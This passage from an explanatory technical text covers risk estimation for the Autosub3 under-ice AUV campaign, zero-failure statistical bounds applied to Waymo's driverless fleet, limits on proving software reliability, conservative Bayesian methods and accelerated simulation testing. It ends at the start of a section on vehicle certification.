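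Curtin is an odd choice for the optimistic model, because the report names Jones and Barbara Fletcher as the optimists when it discusses the ice-shelf answers. Fletcher's average answer there was 0.07, about the same as Jones's, while Curtin's was 0.20. The model might have produced still lower risks if it had included Fletcher instead of Curtin.

The optimists and pessimists agreed about some of the worst faults. On mission 395, the line attached to a recovery float came out of its housing and jammed the propeller. In open water this was mainly a recovery problem, but under an ice shelf the optimists put the chance of losing the vehicle at 0.98, and the pessimists at 0.83. Either estimate was high enough for the engineers to conclude that they had to secure the line before the campaign.

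### From faults to a survival curve

The engineers next had to convert the probabilities for individual faults into the chance that the vehicle would survive a mission of a given length. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which lowers the survival estimate at each death according to how many patients were still under observation.

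In its usual form, the method recognises only deaths and survivals. Griffiths's earlier analysis had therefore treated each serious fault as either a certain loss or no loss at all. Brito and colleagues let a fault count as a fraction of a loss:

*S*(*r*) = Π (1 − *P*(*eᵢ*)/*nᵢ*), over all faults at ranges *rᵢ* below *r*

Here *S*(*r*) is the probability of surviving to range *r*, *P*(*eᵢ*) is the pooled probability that fault *i* would cause the vehicle's loss, and *nᵢ* is the number of cases still at risk at range *rᵢ*.

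Suppose five missions end at 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 kilometres. A fault at 10 kilometres has a 0.2 chance of losing the vehicle under an ice shelf, and the homing fault occurs at 40 kilometres. All five missions reached 10 kilometres and three reached 40, so

*S*(50) = (1 − 0.2/5) × (1 − 0.478/3) = 0.96 × 0.84 = 0.81.

If the first fault had a probability of only 0.01 in open water, the same log would give a survival probability there of 0.998 × 0.993, or about 0.99. The engineers could therefore use missions in easy water to estimate the risk somewhere the vehicle had never been, as long as the experts judged the consequences correctly and no new kinds of fault appeared.

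The estimate becomes less reliable with distance because *nᵢ* shrinks as missions end. A fault with a probability of 0.5 lowers the survival estimate by 1.25% when 40 missions are still running, but by 25% when only two are. Serious faults on mission 402, including a network failure 274 kilometres into the run, therefore strongly affected the far end of the curve.

### Running where the ship can still reach

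The optimistic curve for the ice shelf drops by about 0.10 over the first 30 kilometres and by only about 0.02 over the next 70. Many faults show up early, which makes sense if technicians introduce them during assembly or maintenance, as the Autosub2 board suspected. A loose connector, for example, may fail within hours of the dive. If the vehicle first runs 30 kilometres in open water, the crew can catch such a fault and recover the vehicle. Brito and Griffiths put the chance that it then survives 70 kilometres under the ice at about 0.98.

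The stretch in recoverable water is the monitoring distance. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that the vehicle is lost by range *r*, so that *F*(*r*) = 1 − *S*(*r*). If the vehicle has already survived distance *y*, its probability of loss before total distance *x* is

(*F*(*x*) − *F*(*y*)) / (1 − *F*(*y*))

The numerator is the probability of a loss between *y* and *x*. The denominator excludes cases where the vehicle failed before *y*, because the crew would have recovered it.

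The Kaplan–Meier curve is a poor input for this formula because it falls in steps. Between two steps *F*(*x*) equals *F*(*y*), so the formula gives zero risk. Brito and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth Weibull curve, *F*(*r*) = 1 − exp(−(*r*/*α*)^*β*), to 1,000 copies of each fault. A fault with a 0.478 probability of loss would become 478 losses and 522 survivals. When *β* is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels further, so monitoring helps. If *β* were 1, every kilometre would be equally risky, and a clean test run would not lower the risk on the next stretch.

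NOC's engineers later fitted a curve during the campaign itself, with *α* = 3,055 kilometres and *β* = 0.5716. On that curve *F*(28) is 0.0661 and *F*(60) is 0.1004. A vehicle that has survived its first 28 kilometres then has a

(0.1004 − 0.0661) / (1 − 0.0661) = 0.037

chance of loss before it reaches 60 kilometres. Over three such missions, monitoring lowers the risk from about 27% to about 11%.

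### Four campaigns and four limits

Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey wanted Autosub3 to explore beneath the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier, where warm deep water melts the ice from below. He proposed a minimum and a desirable set of missions. Either set might or might not have to cross fast ice, which is sea ice attached to the coast or the glacier, so the team had four scenarios to assess.

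| Scenario | Missions | Estimated loss without mitigation | Loss the Director accepted | Monitoring distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum, no fast ice | Three of 60 km in open water and three of 60 km under the ice shelf | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| 2. Minimum, with fast ice | Three of 120 km under fast ice and three of 120 km, half under fast ice and half under the shelf | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
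| 3. Desirable, no sea ice | Scenario 1, plus three of 120 km under the ice shelf | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| 4. Desirable, with fast ice | Scenario 2, plus three of 180 km, 60 km under fast ice and 120 km under the shelf | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

In each range, the lower figure comes from the optimistic experts and the higher from the pessimistic ones. The fitted Weibull curves gave slightly higher figures, from 29–63% for the smallest campaign to 72–97% for the largest. Even the optimistic figures were well above the Director's limit in every scenario.

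To reduce the estimates, the engineers redesigned the actuator that had failed on mission 402 and removed all of that mission's faults from the calculation. They also assumed Autosub3 would complete ten further 5-kilometre missions without a fault. With these changes and 25 kilometres of monitoring, the optimistic estimate was still 30% for scenario 3 and 39% for scenario 4. They then lengthened the monitoring distance for each scenario until the estimate met its limit. Using a single long distance would have wasted ship time on the smaller campaigns.

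### How firm the distances were

The monitoring distances rest on the optimistic model alone, which for the ice shelf draws on two of the eight experts. Brito and colleagues had some reason to favour that model. They had queried several unusually high judgements that seemed to depend on misunderstandings, and expected the estimates to fall once the experts reconsidered. One expert, for example, had based four answers on Griffiths's earlier assessment. But the experts had not yet revised anything when the team calculated the distances. The required distance also depended on whose judgements it was based on. Griffiths's own curve had implied about 25 kilometres of monitoring, roughly half of what the panel's optimistic curve required for the largest campaign.

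The assumption of trouble-free trials was also optimistic. In the report's alternative calculation, which assumed longer trials in summer 2008 with one serious fault, the distances rose to 30, 34, 48 and 53 kilometres. A serious fault did occur in the real trials that June, on mission 426, and NOC's own experts estimated a 0.67 probability that such a fault would cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf. Brito and Griffiths nevertheless give the shorter distances for the campaign.

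A larger problem is how the worked example counts the monitored kilometres. In the formula, *x* is the total distance since launch. The example sets *x* to 60, which leaves the vehicle only 32 kilometres to run after its monitored 28. Jenkins's plan called for 60 kilometres under the ice after the monitored stretch, so *x* should be 88. The same curve then gives a risk of 6.1% per mission and about 17% for three missions, well above the 10% that the Director had accepted for scenario 1.

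The published estimates seem to count the monitored distance as part of the mission. For scenario 1, the report gives a 10% risk of loss with 28 kilometres of monitoring and 3.5% with 48. The later curve gives about 11% and 4% if the monitored distance is included in the 60 kilometres. If monitoring comes before the 60 kilometres, Autosub3 would need to run about 185 kilometres, nearly half its 400-kilometre range, before each of three missions to bring their combined risk down to 10%. The exact figure depends on a curve fitted after the original decision, but monitoring probably reduced the risk less than the team believed.

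### Eight missions at Pine Island Glacier

The icebreaker *Nathaniel B. Palmer* reached Pine Island Bay in January 2009 and found no sea ice, which was unusual. The team decided to run scenario 1 and then the longer missions of scenario 3.

| Mission | Total distance | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 427 | 37.5 km | Test in open water | Minor faults, which the crew corrected |
| 428 | 101 km | 30 km in under the ice and back | Success |
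| 429 | 113 km | 30 km in and back | Success |
| 430 | 107 km | 30 km in and back | Success |
| 431 | 183 km | 55 km in, with 60 km planned | Collision with the ice, but the vehicle returned |
| 432 | 27.2 km | Test after repairs | No faults |
| 433 | 157 km | 55 km in and back | Success |
| 434 | 167 km | 45 km in, with side runs of 10 km | Success |

The sequence was a staged trial. Mission 428 began with a two-hour test, and the crew retrieved and checked the data before sending the vehicle under the ice. They repeated the 30-kilometre penetration twice before attempting a longer one. The total distances also suggest that monitoring was tight, since Mission 428 left 41 kilometres outside the ice for the outward and return legs combined, less than the 43 kilometres that scenario 3 required before the vehicle entered the ice.

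On mission 431, Autosub3 hit the wall of a crevasse in the underside of the ice. Its collision avoidance failed, and its emergency program ended the survey 55 kilometres from the ice edge. The vehicle still returned to the meeting point in open water. The collision damaged its nose, the pipework of an instrument that measures temperature and salinity, and a connector for the acoustic link. In *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*, McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009) call the incident a "close scrape" and count the mission among the campaign's six successes.

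### Whether to go back

The damage was easy to repair, but the collision made it much harder to decide whether to continue. NOC had already lost one Autosub under an ice shelf, but the instruments had revealed a ridge about 300 metres high across the seabed beneath the glacier, and the scientists wanted two more missions to map it.

Three NOC engineers assessed the new faults on board. They put the probability of losing the vehicle at 0.58 for the collision fault and 0.01 for a minor fault on mission 429. With these added to the model, Brito and Griffiths estimated a risk of about 5% for each further mission and 9% for the two together, based on 100 kilometres under the ice and 48 kilometres of monitoring. The Director authorised both missions. The crew first ran a 27-kilometre test in open water. On mission 433, the vehicle was set to turn back when the space between the seabed and the ice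 became too small.

The estimate of 5% has the same counting problem. The formula gives 5% when *x* is 100, which leaves only 52 kilometres after monitoring. If the vehicle travels 48 kilometres while monitored and then 100 under the ice, *x* is 148, and the risk is about 8% per mission, or 15% for both missions. The Director might still have accepted a 15% risk, given the 20% limit for the whole of scenario 3 and the value of the discovery.

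The collision also exposed a weakness in relying on the fault log. The log came from missions in open water, where there are no crevasses, so the experts had no such collision to assess. A monitoring run in open water could not have revealed the fault either. Engineers afterwards added the collision to the curve as one event among dozens, which spread its effect over every kilometre the vehicle had run. But the next missions would return to the same cavity, where the chance of another encounter was presumably higher than average. The change to the turning rule addressed that danger better than the revised curve did.

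Moving ice can create a similar problem without any fault in the vehicle. Pebody (2008) reports in *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* that in August 2004, a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across Autosub2's route blocked its way as it returned from a 144-kilometre mission off north-east Greenland.

### What the safe return proves

Autosub3 returned from its last mission on 31 January 2009, after almost four days and 510 kilometres under the ice. Brito and Griffiths attribute its survival to many years of reliability improvements. This is plausible, but the outcome is weak evidence about how large the risk was. A vehicle with a 10% chance of loss on each mission would survive six missions 53% of the time. The next section covers the limits that engineers can derive from a run of successful missions.

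The campaign allows a rough comparison between the two groups of experts. For scenario 3, which involved a similar distance under the ice, the optimists' original estimates implied a 47% chance of survival and the pessimists' implied 14%. The vehicle's safe return was about three times as likely under the optimists' estimates. But both groups made their estimates for the vehicle before repairs and monitoring, so the pessimists could have been right about the unmodified Autosub3.

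Even if its percentages were too low, the process was useful because it made the engineers identify which faults would be fatal under the ice, repair the worst of them and agree on an acceptable loss before the ship sailed. When the collision happened, they had a procedure for deciding what to do next, which the Autosub2 team had lacked.

### Ran under the Dotson ice shelf

Ran, a University of Gothenburg AUV, had a longer record under Antarctic ice than Autosub3 had in 2009, and its operators also built up its missions in stages. It worked beneath the Thwaites ice shelf in 2019, and in 2022 it covered more than 1,000 kilometres beneath the Dotson ice shelf, going up to 17 kilometres in. The team returned to Dotson in January 2024 to repeat the survey. Ran completed one dive and disappeared under the ice on a later one.

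As with Autosub2, nobody has a wreck to examine, so the cause remains unknown. The loss does not show that the staged approach failed or that the operators took an unreasonable risk, because even a small risk adds up over repeated missions. A vehicle with a 5% chance of loss on each mission has a 46% chance of being lost within 12 missions.

Earlier successes may also be weaker evidence about the next mission than they seem. Between campaigns, the ice changes, and technicians service the vehicle and ship it across the world, which can introduce new faults. Autosub3's engineers allowed for part of this by restarting the survival curve at each launch and requiring a monitored run every time. Such a run can catch a badly fitted connector, but not a change in the ice far inside the cavity.

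### Estimating risk in other waters

The Autosub3 experts spent three or four hours each on four fixed settings. An operator who expects thinner sea ice, or has a weaker ship, would need to ask them again, but *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* (2016) offers a way to adjust their existing answers instead. It uses a Bayesian network, the kind of probability model the parking researchers used to estimate whether a detector was working.

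The network for sea ice has four inputs: the experts' original probability of loss for a fault, the thickness of the ice, the share of the sea it covers, and the ship's icebreaking class. Ice can endanger the vehicle directly and can also slow the ship that comes to recover it. The network estimates the two effects separately, then combines them into a new probability of loss for the fault. Engineers put this value into the same Kaplan–Meier formula to obtain a new survival curve.

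A simplified example shows how the ship's part works. Suppose a fault has a 2% chance of losing the vehicle if the ship can reach it and a 30% chance if it cannot. In thin ice, where the ship gets through 90% of the time, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048.

If the ice is heavier and the ship can get through only 40% of the time, the risk rises to 0.188. The fault and the vehicle are the same in both cases, so the operator could lower the risk by hiring a more capable icebreaker.

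The method saves the experts' time, but one or more of them must still use their judgement to fill in the tables that link ice to ship speed and ship speed to loss. According to the paper, the original setting must also be close enough to the new one. An estimate for open water, for instance, would be a bad starting point for a vehicle exploring a mid-ocean ridge or a rocky coast. The prototype leaves out the distance between ship and vehicle, which would matter greatly for a vehicle stranded far under the ice. Its designers suggest adding this distance later.

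Mistakes by people and organisations are harder to fit into such a network. Human error caused 22% of Autosub2's recorded faults and about 10% of Autosub3's, a drop that Brito and Griffiths suggest may reflect more efficient working practices. In *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations*, Loh, Brito and colleagues (2020) argue that most methods concentrate on technical faults and neglect organisational factors, which their own method adds to the analysis of Antarctic missions. The Autosub2 board had found both kinds of problem in a single loss: a probable fault in assembly or maintenance, and a team with no formal procedure for assessing risk.

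## What failure-free miles and missions can prove

Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions under the ice in 2009, and many robotaxi fleets have never killed anyone. Such a record puts an upper limit on the risk but cannot show that the risk is zero. Engineers can calculate how that limit falls with more failure-free miles or missions.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of *λ* per mile and its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is

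e^(−*λn*)

At an average of one failure per million miles, the chance of driving the first million without a failure is about 37%, so such a record would be unremarkable. The chance of driving three million without a failure is only about 5%. After three million failure-free miles, an engineer can therefore reject a failure rate of one per million or higher, with about a 5% risk of being misled by luck.

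To get a general formula, the engineer chooses a confidence level *C* and finds the rate at which a clean record would have a chance of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*λn*) equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

*λ* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*n*

After *n* failure-free miles or missions, the upper bound on the failure rate per mile or mission is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, 4.6/*n* at 99% and 0.7/*n* at 50%. The car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for components.

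The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an engineer also has to state how likely different rates seemed before the trial.

### The largest driverless fleet

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need

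−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 vehicles and about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they released the cars.

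Waymo has since driven that distance in service. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet passed 275 million in early July.

But the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars: a pile-up in San Francisco, a motorcyclist's collision in Arizona, and a crash in Dallas in August 2026 that killed a pedestrian. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The human figure, however, includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison cannot simply leave these out.

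Each death raises the mileage a fleet needs. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Observed rate at that mileage, compared with 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | No deaths |
| 1 | 435 million | 79% lower |
| 2 | 578 million | 68% lower |
| 3 | 711 million | 61% lower |
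| 10 | 1.56 billion | 41% lower |

Two of the three crashes happened before the end of June. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles put the 95% upper limit at 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human figure. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because the San Francisco crash involved at least five other vehicles, and the national statistics would set that death against the miles of all the vehicles involved, not just Waymo's. Still, Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

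The number of miles required also depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* cites an estimate by the researcher Philip Koopman that unimpaired drivers cover perhaps 200 million miles per death. Showing that an autonomous vehicle matches them would take about 600 million miles without a death. The benchmark can also change during the trial, since the US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

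A small improvement is much harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it with 95% confidence. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers. The objection matters for a fleet with few deaths, which could demonstrate its safety within the distances in the table. It has little effect on the 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance and the Gaussian works well for counts of that size.

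### Forty clean missions

AUV operators usually count missions. If each mission has a probability *p* of losing the vehicle, the chance of *n* safe returns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*)

After 40 missions without a loss, the 95% upper limit on the risk of loss is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2% per mission. The road formula gives nearly the same answer, 7.5%. A vehicle with a 7.2% risk would have a 53% chance of being lost within its next ten missions, so 40 clean missions don't rule out a serious problem. To get the limit below 1%, the operator would need 299 clean missions, which would take about 30 years at ten a year.

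For Autosub3's six missions, the limit is 39%. Its engineers needed the fault log and the expert panel because the safe returns alone could not have supported a 10% limit for a campaign.

The result also depends on whether engineers count kilometres or missions. Autosub3 covered 510 kilometres under the ice, which puts an upper limit on the risk of 0.59% per kilometre, or 30% for a 60-kilometre run. Kilometres are the better unit if the danger comes mainly from the ice along the route, but missions are better if it comes from mistakes in preparing the vehicle, because each launch brings a new chance of a loose connector.

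### Why miles are not interchangeable

Both formulas assume that all exposure is equally informative. This holds only if the machine keeps the same software and stays within the same operating envelope, past miles are representative of future ones, and failures are independent.

The assumption about the envelope can fail when a fleet enters a new city. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in fog. Its 2.75 million foggy miles show only that the death rate in fog is at most 109 per 100 million miles. If the company then enters a city where 10% of the driving is in fog, the death rate there could be as high as 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the original limit, and still be consistent with the fleet's record.

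A fleet entering its first winter may have no relevant safety record. Waymo says the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, but *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company now offers rides in Denver. Dry miles in Phoenix provide evidence about many of the car's components, but they do not set an upper bound on the risk on a snowy street. Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles.

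The mix of miles can be unrepresentative even within one city. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the areas where its cars drive most, which matters because crash rates differ greatly between neighbourhoods. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crashes are generally more frequent late at night, so the benchmark crash rate is too low for a fleet that drives mostly at night and too high for one that drives mostly by day.

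Cars in a fleet also share flaws. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed work zone on US Route 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. They ran the same system and met the same closure, so the incident was closer to one repeated failure than to three independent ones.

Shared flaws can make a clean record much weaker evidence of safety than its mileage suggests. A power cut can affect every robotaxi in a city at once, as in San Francisco in 2025. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has operated through two large power cuts without a failure. The cars may have driven many thousands of miles during them, but the fleet has faced only two independent tests. The 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of failing in the next power cut is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. AUV missions in one campaign are similarly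 linked, because they share a crew, a vehicle and a stretch of ice.

### What an update does to the record

On a strict reading, every software update resets the mileage count to zero. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and receives new software every two months. Each version covers about 33 million miles before the next replaces it. Even a perfect record over that distance shows only that the version's death rate is below about 9 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate.

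Miles driven by earlier versions of a car are only partial evidence about a new version, because most of the car stays the same but even a small change can have serious effects. Waymo pools its miles from all versions, arguing that dividing them would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. That is reasonable for measuring how the service has performed so far, but the company relies on its release criteria to decide whether a new version is ready.

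Updates to neural networks are especially hard to assess because, as Wiesbrock points out, engineers have to retrain the network to correct an error and cannot just fix one faulty line of code. The new version may then get images wrong that the old one got right. Replay can reveal such losses, but only in situations the fleet has already recorded.

An update also may not fix the fault it was meant to fix. Waymo returned to freeways in July 2026 after its construction-zone recall, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In November, after the Route 101 incident, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways. If no such incident occurred in between, a count restarted in July would have shown about four months without one.

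A developer who restarts the count of failure-free miles or missions after every repair can always present a clean record, so earlier failures should stay in the calculation until separate evidence shows that the repair works. If the repair concerns construction zones, that evidence could come from track tests with cones, signs and barriers in many layouts.

### The limits that software engineers found in 1993

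Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades earlier. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure bound, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers running day and night about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing could not establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. They found that reliability-growth models, which engineers fit to the failures they see as they correct bugs, would still require too much testing. If the time between failures has grown from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000, such a model extends the trend, but a trend over 1,000 hours is poor evidence about a billion.

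Another approach is to have separate teams write two versions of the program. Suppose each version fails on one input in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together on only one input in 10 billion. But both teams may make the same mistake on a difficult input. To measure how often both versions fail together, engineers would need about as many tests as they had hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli therefore say that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a carmaker that multiplies the miss rates of a camera and a radar, since heavy rain can affect both.

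Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will get through the next 1,000 hours, the engineer would first need 99,000 hours without a failure.

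In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood says that the levels of reliability engineers can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". Standards have not fully overcome this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, though another part of the standard recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

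Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the aviation rate. A large fleet can accumulate enough hours to test whether it meets that target, but only by carrying passengers for years. Because the developer doesn't have those hours at release, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from less exposure.

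### Counting milder crashes

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure its injury rate much sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. For reported crashes of any kind, it would need 1.6 million miles without a crash.

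In the human figures, there are about 71 reported injuries per death. A driverless fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers should also have 80% fewer deaths if the same ratio holds, but the fleet's ratio may be different. Suppose the fleet has 15 injuries per 100 million miles, but its rare mistakes happen at freeway speed and one of the 15 injuries is fatal. Its death rate is then about the same as the human one.

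Automation appears to change the mix of crashes. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. This shift could be good, since collisions at junctions are often severe, but it means that a single ratio taken from human crashes may not apply to the cars. The human injury figures are also uncertain, because many drivers never report minor crashes. If police records omit 32% of injury crashes, the true rate is 47% higher than the recorded one.

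Engineers can improve the estimate by giving each collision a probability of death based on its type and the change in speed. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, so those collisions are weak evidence about the rate of deaths. As with Autosub3's faults, someone has to estimate the probability that a minor event would have been a disaster.

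Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid some deadly human mistakes, but it cannot show how often the cars would make deadly mistakes of their own, because all the reconstructed crashes involved human drivers.

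### Starting from a modest belief

Engineers usually begin a trial with some opinion of the machine, based on how the developers worked and how it performed in earlier tests. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with the trial results, but an assessor must normally give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only one or two beliefs. The method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped to develop it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

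Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that an AUV's risk of loss is at most 1% per mission. The vehicle then completes 40 missions safely, and the operator wants to know how likely it is that the risk is at most 5%.

1. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly 1%, because a lower risk would make the clean record more likely and so raise the final confidence.
2. It puts the other 20% just above 5%. Vehicles with a much higher risk would probably have been lost during the 40 missions, so the record would count strongly against them.
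3. The chance of 40 safe missions is 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669 at a 1% risk and 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.129 at a 5% risk.
4. The probability that the risk is at most 5% is therefore at least

(0.8 × 0.669) / (0.8 × 0.669 + 0.2 × 0.129) = 0.95

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assessor's initial belief. For the car, the assessor believes that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate and wants 95% confidence that it does not exceed the human rate.

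| Belief before the trial | AUV: confidence in a risk of at most 5% after 40 clean missions | Car: clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 300 million |
| 80% | 95% | 159 million |
| 90% | 98% | 76 million |
| None, using the zero-failure bound | 87% | 275 million |

An assessor who is only 50% sure gains nothing over the zero-failure bound, while one who is 90% sure needs little more than a quarter of the miles but has to justify the 90%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this reasoning to road tests in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The method improves on informal judgement by making the role of prior belief explicit, but that belief can still be wrong, and experts can disagree widely, as they did over Autosub3.

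After a loss, the method also requires the assessor to state the lowest believable risk. Without that limit, if one of the 40 missions had ended in a loss, the least favourable prior would put the 80% at zero risk. A loss is impossible at zero risk, so no confidence would remain.

### Justifying the next small step

An operator can let a machine drive another thousand miles without first proving that it will be safe for the next billion. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini develop this idea in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022). The operator starts with a short period of operation and uses each failure-free period to support a longer one.

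Under the 1993 formula, someone with no prior opinion should expect a 9% chance of failure when extending a clean record by 10%, and about a 1% chance when extending it by 1%. But doubling the total exposure brings a 50% chance of at least one failure, whether the operator does it in one step or a hundred. Small steps help only if the operator checks the results after each one and is willing to stop.

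A strong prior belief that a system is free of faults considerably lowers the estimated risk. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no fault that could cause a certain kind of failure. If the system has run without such a failure, the chance of one occurring over the same amount of operation again is then at most about 2.6%. Such a belief may be reasonable for a small, formally verified monitor. It is much harder to defend for a neural network in city traffic, where another road user can hit even a perfect car.

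The next step also has to resemble the previous ones for a failure-free record to support it. A fleet that adds 10% more cars on the same streets can draw on its record, while one that adds freeways needs mostly new evidence. Autosub3's collision happened on the first mission to take it more than 30 kilometres under the ice, into a part of the cavity it had never visited.

### Making dangerous encounters more common

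Most miles are uneventful and contain little information about crashes. In accelerated testing, engineers use a simulator to make dangerous encounters much more frequent, then correct for this when they calculate the result. The statistical technique, importance sampling, is much older than driverless cars. If a test includes an encounter more often than real traffic does, each crash in it receives the weight

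*w* = (frequency in real traffic) / (frequency in the test)

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles in real traffic, but once every 10 miles in the simulator. Each crash that follows then has a weight of 0.0001. If the car has 20 such crashes in 100,000 simulated miles, the estimated rate in real traffic is

20 × 0.0001 / 100,000 = 2 crashes per 100 million miles.

At that rate, engineers would expect 20 crashes in a billion miles of ordinary driving, so the test is 10,000 times as efficient.

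Feng, Sun and colleagues brought the approach wide attention with *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers around a test car to make dangerous moves at critical moments. To make the training practical, they removed uneventful moments from the data, so the algorithm learned only from those that affected safety. They then drove a real automated car on highway and city test tracks while feeding simulated traffic to its software. They reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

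The result is accurate only if the weights are. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate in the example is 6 per 100 million miles instead of 2. Rare encounters are the hardest to count, so their weights are often the least certain figures in the calculation. The result also depends on the simulated drivers and sensors behaving realistically.

A danger that nobody thought to make more common in the test is a bigger problem. Suppose the car in the example also has 10 crashes per 100 million ordinary miles, for a reason the engineers don't suspect. The test includes about 90,000 ordinary miles, so it has less than a 1% chance of producing any of these crashes. The engineers would then report 2 crashes per 100 million miles when the true figure is about 12. Construction zones or floodwater could cause such an error if the test's designers had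 concentrated on other drivers.

Later work combines accelerated tests with fixed scenarios. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues propose a licensing test of basic skills, followed by a test in simulated traffic that estimates the crash rate. They tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of 14 scenarios and had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. No plausible error in the weights could explain a gap that large, but if a car's estimated crash rate were only slightly below the human rate, a modest error could reverse the conclusion that the car is safer than a human driver.

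## How road vehicles are certified

A developer cannot drive enough miles before launch to show that its cars rarely kill anyone, so the authority that approves them has to rely on other evidence. It can set fixed tests that every vehicle must pass. It can also ask the developer for a safety case and judge whether its argument is sound, which is the main approach in the UN rules of June 2026. Countries also disagree about who should decide whether a vehicle meets the rules. In Europe and Japan, an authority must grant type approval to a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal standards.

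### How a safety case is built

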